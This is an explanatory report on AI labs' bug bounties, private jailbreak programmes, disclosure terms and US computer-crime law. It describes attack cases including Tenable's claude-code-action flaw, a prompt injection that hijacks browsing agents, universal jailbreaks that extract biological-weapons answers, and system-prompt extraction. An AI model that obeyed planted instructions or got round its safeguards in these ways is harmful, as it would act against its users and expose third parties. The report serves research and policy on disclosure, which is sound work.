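# Bug bounties and security-research rules at AI labs, and who decides what counts as legitimate research

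## What are bug bounties and safe harbours, and how did AI labs come to run them?

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws in its systems and report them under its published rules. Software companies have made such offers since the 1990s. A *vulnerability disclosure programme* is the broader term for any published channel and set of rules for reporting flaws, with or without payment. Many programmes include a safe harbour, a promise to researchers who follow the rules. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue them or report them to the authorities. It may also offer a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend or restrict their accounts, which is important when researchers can reach the product only through an account.

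OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opened its first bug bounty in 2023, and by 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was also paying people who reported flaws. Both borrowed the arrangement from software security, where the company being tested writes and applies the rules. Few people object to this when the product is a photo editor. But a flaw in an AI model could let someone get instructions for growing a pathogen, so even people who have never used the product have a stake in whether the company acts on the report.

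### The life of a report

On 12 February 2026 the security company Tenable told Anthropic about a security flaw in claude-code-action. This tool lets Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, work inside projects on GitHub, a site where developers keep and share code. The tool automatically approved any add-on program listed in a project's settings file. An outsider could propose a change to a project that added a settings file listing their own program. Once someone with the right privileges started the tool, for instance by posting a comment, the outsider's program ran with access to all the passwords and keys that the project's automated jobs used (Tenable, 2026).

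The researcher finds the flaw and writes the report, which then usually goes through a bounty platform, a firm that hosts programmes and handles reports for the companies that pay it. HackerOne does this for Anthropic and Bugcrowd for OpenAI. In the rules of its public bounty, which date from three months after Tenable's report, Anthropic asks for steps that its staff can repeat and a working proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack succeeds. Researchers must also label their test traffic with their HackerOne name so that Anthropic can match traffic on its servers to a report.

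The next step is triage, which determines whether a report is valid, serious and in scope. A programme's scope lists the systems and kinds of flaw it accepts and those it excludes. The platform may review the report first, but the company makes the final decision. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, and it decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. Within a day of Tenable's report, a HackerOne bot marked it "informative", a label for reports that call for no fix, because it classified the problem as a configuration issue. Tenable objected the same day. Anthropic later fixed the flaw in version 1.0.78 of the tool, so the bot's answer was probably wrong.

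The company's engineers fix the flaw, and the company sets the payment. If two people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only for the first report that its staff can fully reproduce. It pays a single bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause.

Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor about a flaw first and publishes at an agreed time, usually after a fix. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. The result is often a short public advisory. One on GitLab, for another Claude Code flaw, includes an identifier from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-25723), a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, the number of the repaired version, and thanks to the HackerOne user who reported it.

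Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed prevents attackers from learning about it from a published report, but some may find it themselves, and users get no warning in the meantime. RyotaK (2026), a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, published an account in June 2026 of a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub tool that could have let an attacker take over any project using it, including Anthropic's own. The problems had been dealt with by then, but attackers had already exploited variants of some of them.

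### Why a researcher needs permission

To a company, a careful security test can look the same as the start of an attack. Computer-crime laws in many countries distinguish the two by whether the testing was authorised, so researchers want permission from someone entitled to give it. A programme's rules grant that permission in writing, with conditions. Most of the conditions spell out good faith, which means testing to find and report flaws while taking care to avoid harm. Under Anthropic's rules, researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it. They must leave other people's accounts alone, keep no data they come across, and make no threats. In return, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against anyone who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort. The safe harbour clause doesn't promise that Anthropic won't act against researchers' accounts.

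People who test the models themselves have less protection than those who test the software around them. They usually look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give output its safeguards are meant to refuse. Finding one means repeatedly asking for forbidden output. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that this breaks the developers' usage policies, and that a security programme's safe harbour may not cover the tester, because such programmes often exclude jailbreaks. Both have a stake in the issue. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to labs as an individual, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. However, anyone can check their claims about the policies against the published terms.

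### Why a bounty fits a model awkwardly

Engineers can locate and fix a conventional flaw in an AI product as they would in any other software. SecurityWeek reported that a researcher got ChatGPT to query an internal address in the Microsoft cloud that hosts it, and could have gone on to obtain a key to the underlying infrastructure. The researcher reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, OpenAI rated it high severity, and the researcher said it was soon patched.

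One difficulty with model behaviour is that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so a bounty programme has to specify how often an attack must work to count as reproducible. For prompt injection, which is text planted in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the model act against its user, OpenAI (2026) rewards only attacks that work at least half the time. If an attack works exactly half the time, a reviewer who tries it three times still has a one in eight chance of seeing it fail every time. The threshold also excludes attacks that could do real damage. An attack that works a tenth of the time would be expected to hijack a hundred agents if it were sent to a thousand people.

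It can also be hard to tell whether a breach happened at all. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), a report that Bugcrowd published, describes ChatGPT producing what looked like other users' private health data. Models also invent plausible personal details, so such output can be hard to classify, which Uzonyi calls the "hallucination–breach ambiguity problem". By Uzonyi's account, OpenAI reopened the case, accepted it at the top priority rating and paid $2,000. A reviewer could not have told from the output alone whether the data was leaked or invented, but someone with access to OpenAI's records, which only the company has, might have.

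The usual definition of a vulnerability also fits AI models poorly. Security specialists usually define a vulnerability as a weakness that lets someone damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent has damaged none of these. It has answered a question, as it normally does, and the harm lies outside the system. The behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, so an engineer cannot fix it by correcting one faulty number or line of code.

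### From exclusion to private jailbreak bounties

When OpenAI opened its first bounty, with Bugcrowd, on 11 April 2023, it paid only for ordinary security flaws. It gave much the same reason for excluding model safety issues, which it said "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* noted that reports of those issues were to go to a separate form. Researchers had to keep their findings confidential until OpenAI released them, which it aimed to do within 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). Pringle's *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (2023) reported that more than 500 people signed up within about a day and that the programme had already accepted 14 flaws. OpenAI promised public credit only for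 a unique flaw that led to "a code or configuration change", a condition that few jailbreaks could have met.

Google still gives a version of the original reason for leaving model behaviour out of bug bounties, which is that repairing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks once given a few examples. The labs' later actions lend this reply some support.

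Before the summer of 2024, Anthropic ran an invitation-only scheme with HackerOne that paid people for finding safety problems in its released models. That summer it extended the scheme to safeguards it had not yet released, citing, among other things, the voluntary commitments AI companies had made at the White House. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden questions. A jailbreak would count as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

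In the second round, in May 2025, Anthropic (2025) again invited testers to find universal jailbreaks against safeguards that were not yet public. The target was an updated version of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters based on a list of principles about which content to allow and block. Developers can update a filter without retraining the model it guards, so they can respond to a successful attack with something like a patch. The round closed on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved its participants to a successor programme covering the new Claude Opus 4. The programme has since become permanent.

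OpenAI followed in July 2025, a little over two years after it had ruled model behaviour out of its bug bounty. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that would get answers to all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions from a fresh chat (OpenAI, 2025). That September, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute gave the idea cautious approval. They suggested that bounties might do for AI safeguards what vulnerability disclosure does for ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

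Only applicants the lab accepted could take part in these jailbreak bounties, and both labs' continuing programmes require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic explained in 2025 that it kept the group small so that it could give timely feedback. A better reason for caution is that a working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous to share before it is fixed. That reason is weaker after the fix, yet Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent.

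In 2026 the public programmes grew but still mostly excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 25 March, pays for some failures that are not conventional security flaws, such as agents that an attacker can hijack by prompt injection. It excludes jailbreaks and refers people who find them to occasional private campaigns. On 7 May Anthropic closed its older vulnerability disclosure programme and directed all reports to a public bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code. The older programme's terms excluded adversarial testing of models (Anthropic, 2026). The new programme excludes jailbreaks and other model output, but provides an email address for reporting them.

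An exception came that summer, after the US government had restricted Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak that unlocked help with hacking. When the restrictions ended, around 1 July, Anthropic said it would open a HackerOne channel for such jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026). Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement and may publish once the timing is agreed, but the channel pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from Anthropic's biology programme to outside pressure rather than the size of the risk. The sequence of events is consistent with that explanation but cannot prove it.

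By contrast, OpenAI turned its time-limited biology jailbreak bounty into a standing private programme on 9 July, again with a non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026). Its most recent change came in November, when it raised rewards for ordinary security flaws to as much as $172,000 with bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### Accountability, and the five decisions

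At nearly every step of this history, a company was judging research into its own products. Whether that is a problem depends partly on whether anyone can hold the company accountable. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Those consequences can be as informal as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself, but they have to be possible. Otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Bovens does not count transparency as accountability, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular body having the standing to examine it.

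Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but extending his definition to private firms is useful because it shows who is accountable to whom. A researcher in one of these programmes is thoroughly accountable to the company. The researcher must explain and prove the finding, and the company can question the evidence, judge it, and withhold money or legal protection. The company is much less accountable to the researcher. Anthropic commits to evaluating reports promptly and making its best efforts to provide updates, but its public rules name no outside body that can review a decision. Tenable could at least publish its timeline and let readers judge, whereas a participant bound by a non-disclosure agreement would need the lab's consent to do so.

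The labs make five decisions about outsiders' research to which this test applies:

- What outsiders may test. The company draws up the scope, and its safe harbour covers only research that follows the rules.
- Who acted in good faith. Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" on this.
- Which flaws count. Triage settles whether a report is valid and how serious it is, and so what it earns.
- What researchers may publish, and when.
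- Who gets access to the models as research tools. A model that can find holes in other people's software is useful to defenders and burglars alike, so labs restrict such use and lift the restrictions for people they have vetted, under what are known as trusted-access programmes. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it expected to block penetration testing and bug-bounty work until it had better ways to limit them to "known good actors".

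## What do the labs' programmes accept, exclude and pay?

Which programme, if any, will accept a report of a flaw in an AI product depends mostly on whether the flaw is in the software around the model or in the model's own behaviour. The big labs generally accept reports of software flaws from anyone, but they pay for reports of only some kinds of model behaviour.

The table below compares the main programmes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's entries reflect 2026 terms, except where marked, and the top payment for OpenAI's safety bounty comes from SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The entries for the other four companies date from 2025 and may be out of date. They draw on Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*; the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that campaigns on risks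 from AI; and a survey of AI companies' reporting rules in Piao, Li and Woods's *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). A dash means the table has no figure or detail, though the company may still pay or exclude something.

| Programme | Accepts | Excludes | Top payment | Entry | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Conventional flaws in ChatGPT and other products, including access to other people's data | Model output with no security effect (2024 terms) | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Open | November 2026 |
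| OpenAI safety bounty | Prompt injection that works at least half the time, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account bans | Jailbreaks | $7,500 | Open | March 2026 |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its biosafety questions | Everything else | $50,000 | By application | July 2026 |
| Anthropic bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful output, hallucinations | – | Open | May 2026 |
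| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that extract detailed information on biological threats | Conventional security flaws | $35,000 | By application | May 2026 |
| Google abuse bounty | Prompt attacks, extraction of training data, model theft and other abuse risks | Jailbreaks | – | Open | 2025 |
| Microsoft | AI flaws, including model theft and inputs that make a model err | – | – | Open | 2025 |
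| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extraction of training data | Behaviour that researchers can't reproduce consistently | – | Open | 2025 |
| xAI | No bounty for model flaws | – | – | – | July 2025 |

### Separate tracks for software and model behaviour

OpenAI sorts reports into three bounties. In the security bounty, according to Pogorelec, a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base payment of up to $30,000. Only exceptional findings can reach the $100,000 base, with bonuses on top for high-quality reports and loyal contributors. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported that OpenAI had raised the ceiling from $20,000 to $100,000. In November 2026, OpenAI also raised the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws, and their midpoints more than quadrupled on average. This change probably matters more to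 most researchers than the higher ceiling, because few of them will ever find an exceptional flaw.

OpenAI's security bounty has long covered model behaviour only in narrow cases. Its July 2024 terms excluded anything concerning the content of prompts and responses, including getting the model to write malicious code, unless the output had an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on a system in scope. Under those terms, a researcher might have earned a bounty for getting ChatGPT to reveal a real password, but would have earned nothing for getting it to make one up.

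Besides prompt injection, the flaws OpenAI lists for its safety bounty include agents that take disallowed actions on its own website at scale, ways to evade account suspensions, and model output that reveals proprietary information about the model's reasoning. Rewarding reports of these three mainly protects OpenAI rather than its users. OpenAI will also consider unlisted flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The remediation requirement reflects OpenAI's original objection to paying for reports of model behaviour, which was that nobody could fix the behaviour directly. At launch, the safety bounty's top payment was less than a twentieth of what the security bounty now offers. SecurityWeek reported that to earn it, a researcher needed a severe, consistently reproducible issue and clear suggested fixes.

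Only the biology bounty pays for jailbreaks as such. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000, and it may give smaller awards for partial success. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), the 2025 round also required that the winning prompt not set off the moderation system, and offered $10,000 to the first team that got through the ten questions with several prompts instead of one. Since late July 2026 the programme has targeted GPT-5.6 instead of its predecessor. OpenAI promised to tell the programme's researchers about later changes, so someone outside it may not know which models it covers.

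Anthropic draws much the same line between software and behaviour, but its public bounty has further limits. It treats flaws in GitHub automation, the kind of tool in which Tenable found its flaw, as "non-core" unless the researcher can show that they affect a core system. It also treats flaws in preview and beta features as non-core for the first month after release. Non-core flaws presumably earn less, which is a strange incentive because a feature has had the least outside testing in its first month. OpenAI, by contrast, has set aside bonus money for short campaigns on newly launched features.

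Other exclusions put the responsibility on users. Claude Code, for example, has a mode in which it edits files without asking first. If another program on the computer then runs an edited file, Anthropic doesn't count the result as a vulnerability, because the user chose that mode. The only sum in the policy's text is $100, which Anthropic may pay for minor cases, such as a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation.

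Anthropic's application-only programme now pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak. The maximum was $25,000 in the 2025 round, which *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced. Participants get free access to Anthropic's most advanced model with the Constitutional Classifiers running, and Anthropic pays them more the more detailed and accurate the answers they extract are. Anthropic also has a third track, an unpaid channel for hacking jailbreaks.

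Google also distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which it describes in its rules as loopholes that need a fix, from abuse risks, which "are often inherent to product features". For abuse risks, it therefore expects to keep the feature and add protections against large-scale misuse. Its abuse programme covers every service in its main bounty, so many reports about AI could fall within it. The Future of Life Institute says Google accepts reports of several attacks on models but excludes jailbreaks.

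Google and OpenAI have also asked whether a flaw lets someone do anything new. Google's earlier criteria, which Dark Reading's *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products* reproduced, excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that was already online. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that return information people can easily find with a search engine. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for trivia, but it can miss a real danger when each step of a harmful procedure is public and the model finds the steps, puts them in order and corrects the mistakes.

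Meta's programme was narrower in 2025, limiting bounties for model flaws to privacy and security. Microsoft published a separate table for rating the severity of AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor they studied. The Future of Life Institute's entry for xAI covers only bounties for model flaws, so it does not show whether xAI paid for conventional flaws.

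### Three findings under two sets of rules

Suppose a researcher makes three discoveries, each affecting both OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. The first is a bug that shows one customer another customer's chats. The second is text planted on a web page that hijacks a browsing agent in four of ten tries. The third is a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers about biological weapons.

The chat bug is the easy case because OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties both cover it. OpenAI directs reports of access to unauthorised data to its security bounty. A bug it rates critical could earn the researcher up to $30,000 before bonuses, or up to $100,000 if the company considers the finding exceptional. Anthropic's public bounty covers the bug as a flaw in its infrastructure or code, though the policy's text gives no amount. Anthropic forbids attacks on other people's accounts and excludes account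 takeovers from rewards, so the safest demonstration would use two of the researcher's own accounts. A bug that exposes chats by letting an attacker take over the victim's account could fall under the exclusion, even though it would harm the victim at least as much.

OpenAI would pay nothing for the agent hijack if it took the four successes in ten tries at face value, because it requires a success rate of at least 50%. With one more success, the researcher could have qualified for up to $7,500. But ten tries are too few to distinguish a true success rate of 40% from one of 50%. An attack with a true rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten, and one with a true rate of 50% has about a 38% chance of succeeding four times or fewer. With a hundred tries, the 40% attack would have only about a 3% chance of reaching the threshold. OpenAI's announcement doesn't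 specify the number of tries.

The announcement also doesn't address repeated attacks. If an attacker could plant the text in two places, and each attempt independently succeeded 40% of the time, at least one would succeed 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). The researcher might argue that the pair counts as a single attack that passes the test, but OpenAI makes the decision and might disagree.

Anthropic's public policy doesn't require a particular success rate or mention prompt injection by name. It requires a reproducible proof of concept and excludes problems with "model content and responses". A report of a hijacked agent could be accepted or excluded, because the model responded badly to what it read but the surrounding software allowed the harmful action. Anthropic welcomes reports of ways around the prompt that asks a Claude Code user to approve a command, although it warns that many will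 be duplicates while it works on a broader fix. The researcher would therefore do better to present the finding as a failure of permissions than as a bad response. If Anthropic classes it as model behaviour, the researcher can only report it by email, with no assurance that anything will come of it.

A universal jailbreak could earn up to $50,000 from OpenAI and $35,000 from Anthropic, but only through the companies' private programmes, not their public bounties. Researchers must apply and be accepted. The jailbreak must then work on the models and filters those programmes cover, and for the questions the companies have chosen. Anthropic shares its questions only with accepted participants, so outsiders can't check before applying whether a jailbreak is universal enough to qualify. Anthropic's confidentiality terms could also prevent a participant from submitting the same jailbreak to OpenAI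 and collecting both rewards.

A jailbreak can thus earn more than most critical security flaws, at least at OpenAI, so we can't conclude that the labs simply value model safety less. The prompt injection does worst of the three, yet it is the one an ordinary user of a browsing agent is most likely to encounter, since anyone who can edit a web page can attempt it.

### What 264 AI companies accept

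The large labs' rules on AI flaws are unusually detailed. Piao and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh looked at the wider industry in a study for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. Because many companies exaggerate how much AI they use, the researchers chose companies from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market-research firm. Merging duplicates left 264 companies, ranging from developers of large models to sellers of apps and data-science platforms. The researchers looked for each company's reporting rules on bounty platforms, through web searches and in security.txt files, which websites use to publish security contacts, and then checked the company's own site.

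The researchers found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran bug bounties, and 16% accepted reports under published rules but didn't pay for them. The other 21 companies offered little more than a contact address. Model developers did much better than the rest, with only 8% lacking a channel, compared with 68% of data-science platforms. The researchers may have missed some channels, but they point out that someone trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

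Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their rules. The researchers divided what those companies had written about AI into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To test the method, two researchers independently sorted the same 100 randomly chosen passages. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (the statistic corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is a perfect score). One researcher then sorted the rest.

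They also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of AI flaw. The table below shows some of the counts. Model extraction means copying a model or its protected details by querying it, data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data, and an adversarial example is an input altered to make a model produce an error.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Acceptance rate |
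|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial example | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

(In places the study's text gives 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, but its counts support the figures above.)

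The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection means that ten of the fourteen policies that took a position on it accepted it. Those ten companies are about 4% of the full sample. The numbers are so small that most of the rates would change noticeably if two or three companies changed their positions. A company may also accept reports of a flaw that its policy doesn't mention. The company behind Cursor, a programming tool, had no AI terms in its policy but fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code.

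Even so, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too wide for counting problems to explain. When companies described a flaw by the security rule it broke, such as unauthorised access to data, they accepted it 91% of the time. Piao and colleagues suggest that AI flaws fit existing programmes as long as they break a familiar rule, and that what is new is expecting a company to prevent harm from its product's output. They compare this with spell-checkers, which nobody expects to leave abusive messages uncorrected. But a spell-checker adds very little to the abuse, whereas a model that explains how to make a weapon may supply the part the user couldn't have managed alone.

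Self-interest may also help explain the pattern. Piao and colleagues think companies accept reports of model extraction so readily because it threatens their intellectual property, and Google's rules mention that risk. A leak of customers' data exposes a company to lawsuits and lost business, while a jailbreak may harm people who were never its customers. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties pay well for flaws that mainly threaten outsiders, so direct self-interest can't fully explain the pattern.

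The companies' own reasons for excluding AI flaws were more practical. Eight said the flaws had too little demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five objected that such flaws were hard to reproduce, and four considered the risk low. Only two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't patch the problem. Google also argued that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session". This is true of the computer system, but the user can still use the answer to harm people outside the session.

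Piao and colleagues classed 46 of the companies as proactive because these companies told researchers how to report AI flaws, even if only through an unpaid side channel. Another 115 had reporting arrangements that didn't address AI, and 103 were restrictive, mostly because they had no reporting channel at all. Piao and colleagues placed OpenAI among the companies with a side channel, but they collected their data before OpenAI opened its safety bounty, so that label is out of date. They also couldn't measure private programmes, which is a serious gap for jailbreaks because the labs run most paid jailbreak work privately.

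Companies that paid for AI flaws usually paid at least as much for them as for comparable conventional flaws. Of 33 bounties that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional one. Policies that mentioned AI were also more complete in general. For instance, 67% of them had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others.

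The researchers used archived copies of the policies to trace 205 changes to AI terms between 2018 and August 2025. The first was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the sample explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Companies reacted faster to jailbreaks and prompt injection, which became widely known after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The actual delays may have been shorter, since a company could have accepted reports of these flaws under its general terms before it named them.

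Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Of the 1,130 incidents recorded up to December 2024, they used the roughly 320 that they could link to companies in their study. Discrimination and toxic content (26%) and misinformation (15%) together made up 41% of these incidents, yet only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. Security attacks accounted for at most 29%, a figure that also includes failures of models that weren't capable or robust enough.

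The mismatch is real, but the database probably exaggerates it. It relies heavily on press coverage and public submissions, so it is more likely to include a chatbot's offensive remark than a data leak that a company fixes quietly. Bounties are also meant to find flaws that would otherwise stay hidden, and users need no special skill to notice a false or insulting answer. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track content problems through dedicated reporting channels and share enough data for outside researchers to study the harm, but they don't argue that companies should pay for every report of such a problem.

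## When does the law treat testing an AI system as authorised?

A programme's scope determines what a company will pay for and affects which tests are legal. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. The Act has no exception for research, so someone who breaks into a server to warn its owner commits the same basic offence as someone who breaks in out of curiosity.

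Hoping for a bounty could make the offence more serious. A first offence of this kind is usually a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony if the person acted for private financial gain. A prosecutor could argue that a researcher who broke a programme's rules while looking for a paid flaw acted for that reason. Other parts of the Act punish people who deliberately damage a computer by sending it a program or command, and allow victims to sue, in most cases only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

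### What *Van Buren* settled and left open

The Act doesn't define "authorization", so courts have had to. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login for a database of licence plates. In an FBI sting, he took money to look up a plate, which department policy forbade. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this did not violate the Act. The majority held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Using permitted access for a forbidden purpose is not enough. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". It warned that the government's broader reading would extend the Act to a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

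The decision helps people who study AI models through ordinary accounts. If OpenAI lets someone use ChatGPT, that person doesn't commit a crime merely by using it for a study OpenAI would dislike. But in a footnote the Court declined to say whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorised, or whether limits in contracts and policies can too. If written limits count, a company can make access unauthorised by adding a sentence to its terms of service.

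Lower courts have mostly been reluctant to go that far. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fake accounts, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal judge in Washington concluded that breaking those terms would not violate the Act. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the analytics company hiQ had probably not violated the Act by copying LinkedIn profiles that anyone could see without logging in. But later that year a trial judge ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Research can therefore be lawful under the Act and still expose the researcher to a claim for breach of contract.

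### How a company gives and withdraws permission

AI companies' terms prohibit much of what a safety tester does. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had published as of November 2025. All five prohibited some form of "platform abuse", which often included breaching a model's guardrails or getting around a ban. The terms also varied so much in detail that researchers with borderline projects had to guess what a company meant.

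A bounty policy allows some testing that the general terms do not, for the systems and methods in its scope. The policy may include a promise not to sue, but this binds only the company, and prosecutors can still act. A statement that testing within the rules is authorised protects researchers further, because those who follow the rules have not accessed the computer without authorisation, and a prosecutor would have no basis for charging them with that offence.

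A company can authorise tests only of systems it has the right to open to others. The researcher who got ChatGPT to query an internal address in Microsoft's cloud was testing OpenAI's product on Microsoft's machines, and OpenAI couldn't give permission to explore anything else on them. In 2024, HackerOne told the US Copyright Office about a related problem, which is that a model's developer may run a bounty when the businesses that have deployed the model do not. HackerOne has since published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a set of promises that companies can choose to adopt. One of these, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, is to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised research. Such support could help a researcher who is sued, but it doesn't replace the third party's permission.

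### Is a jailbreak unauthorised access?

The best argument that jailbreaking falls outside the Act starts with the fact that someone with a chatbot account has permission to send it text, and a jailbreak is text. The Act defines exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain or alter "information in the computer" that the person isn't entitled to obtain or alter. A model composes its answer on request, so the answer was not already stored in a folder closed to the user. Safeguards also work less consistently than locks. A user who innocently rewords a rejected question may get past them by accident, and it would be odd to treat that as entering a forbidden part of the computer.

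However, a safety filter is a technical barrier, and a person who spends days defeating one can hardly claim to have thought the company left access unrestricted. A jailbreak can also reveal information that was already on the computer. Developers usually give a model hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, and the system may also hold other customers' data. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, under the Act, alleging that Pathway had used prompt injection to extract its system prompt. The same legal theory would apply to a safety researcher.

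OpenAI has also described adversarial prompting as hacking. In a February 2024 motion to dismiss, it accused *The New York Times* of hacking because the newspaper had prompted ChatGPT to collect evidence for its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The accusation was not a claim under the Act, so it shows how a company may describe unwelcome testing but not whether a court would agree.

For an ordinary jailbreak on the researcher's own account, the first argument seems stronger, because *Van Buren* was about entering forbidden areas of a computer, not misusing permitted ones. The case for liability is stronger if a prompt reaches stored information the user was never meant to see, and stronger still if the target belongs to someone else. A researcher who plants text that hijacks a stranger's browsing agent is sending commands to a system without its user's permission. If the agent deletes files,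 the Act's damage provisions may also apply. Running the same test on an agent and accounts the researcher controls removes most of this risk.

Banning a researcher may make their later access unauthorised. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But it held that Power Ventures' access was unauthorised after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and it kept collecting data. A lab could argue that suspending an account has the same effect as such a letter. If a court agreed, a researcher who opened a second account to finish a study would face greater legal risk than before the suspension. The lab would have created that risk by suspending the account, possibly through an automated system and without anyone looking at the research.

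### What federal prosecutors have promised

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results mainly to improve the security or safety of that type of device or service, or of the people who use it. Looking for flaws in order to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify, even if the person calls it research.

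The policy also settles, for federal prosecutors, part of the question the Supreme Court left open. They may not charge someone with exceeding authorised access merely for breaking the terms of a web service that is open to the public. That charge requires the person to have entered an area that the computer's code or configuration makes off limits. But prosecutors may treat access as unauthorised once the owner has clearly revoked permission, for instance in a cease-and-desist letter that the person received and understood.

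Under this policy, a public official decides whether the researcher acted in good faith, and the company doesn't have to agree. That is an advantage over a private safe harbour, but the protection is limited. The Justice Department can change the policy without Congress's approval, and defendants can't enforce it in court. It also doesn't bind the states, which have their own hacking laws. In 2021 a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* found teachers' Social Security numbers in the source code of a public Missouri website, and the paper held the story until the state had removed them. Missouri's governor still called for a prosecution. The reporter waited about four months before the county prosecutor declined to bring charges.

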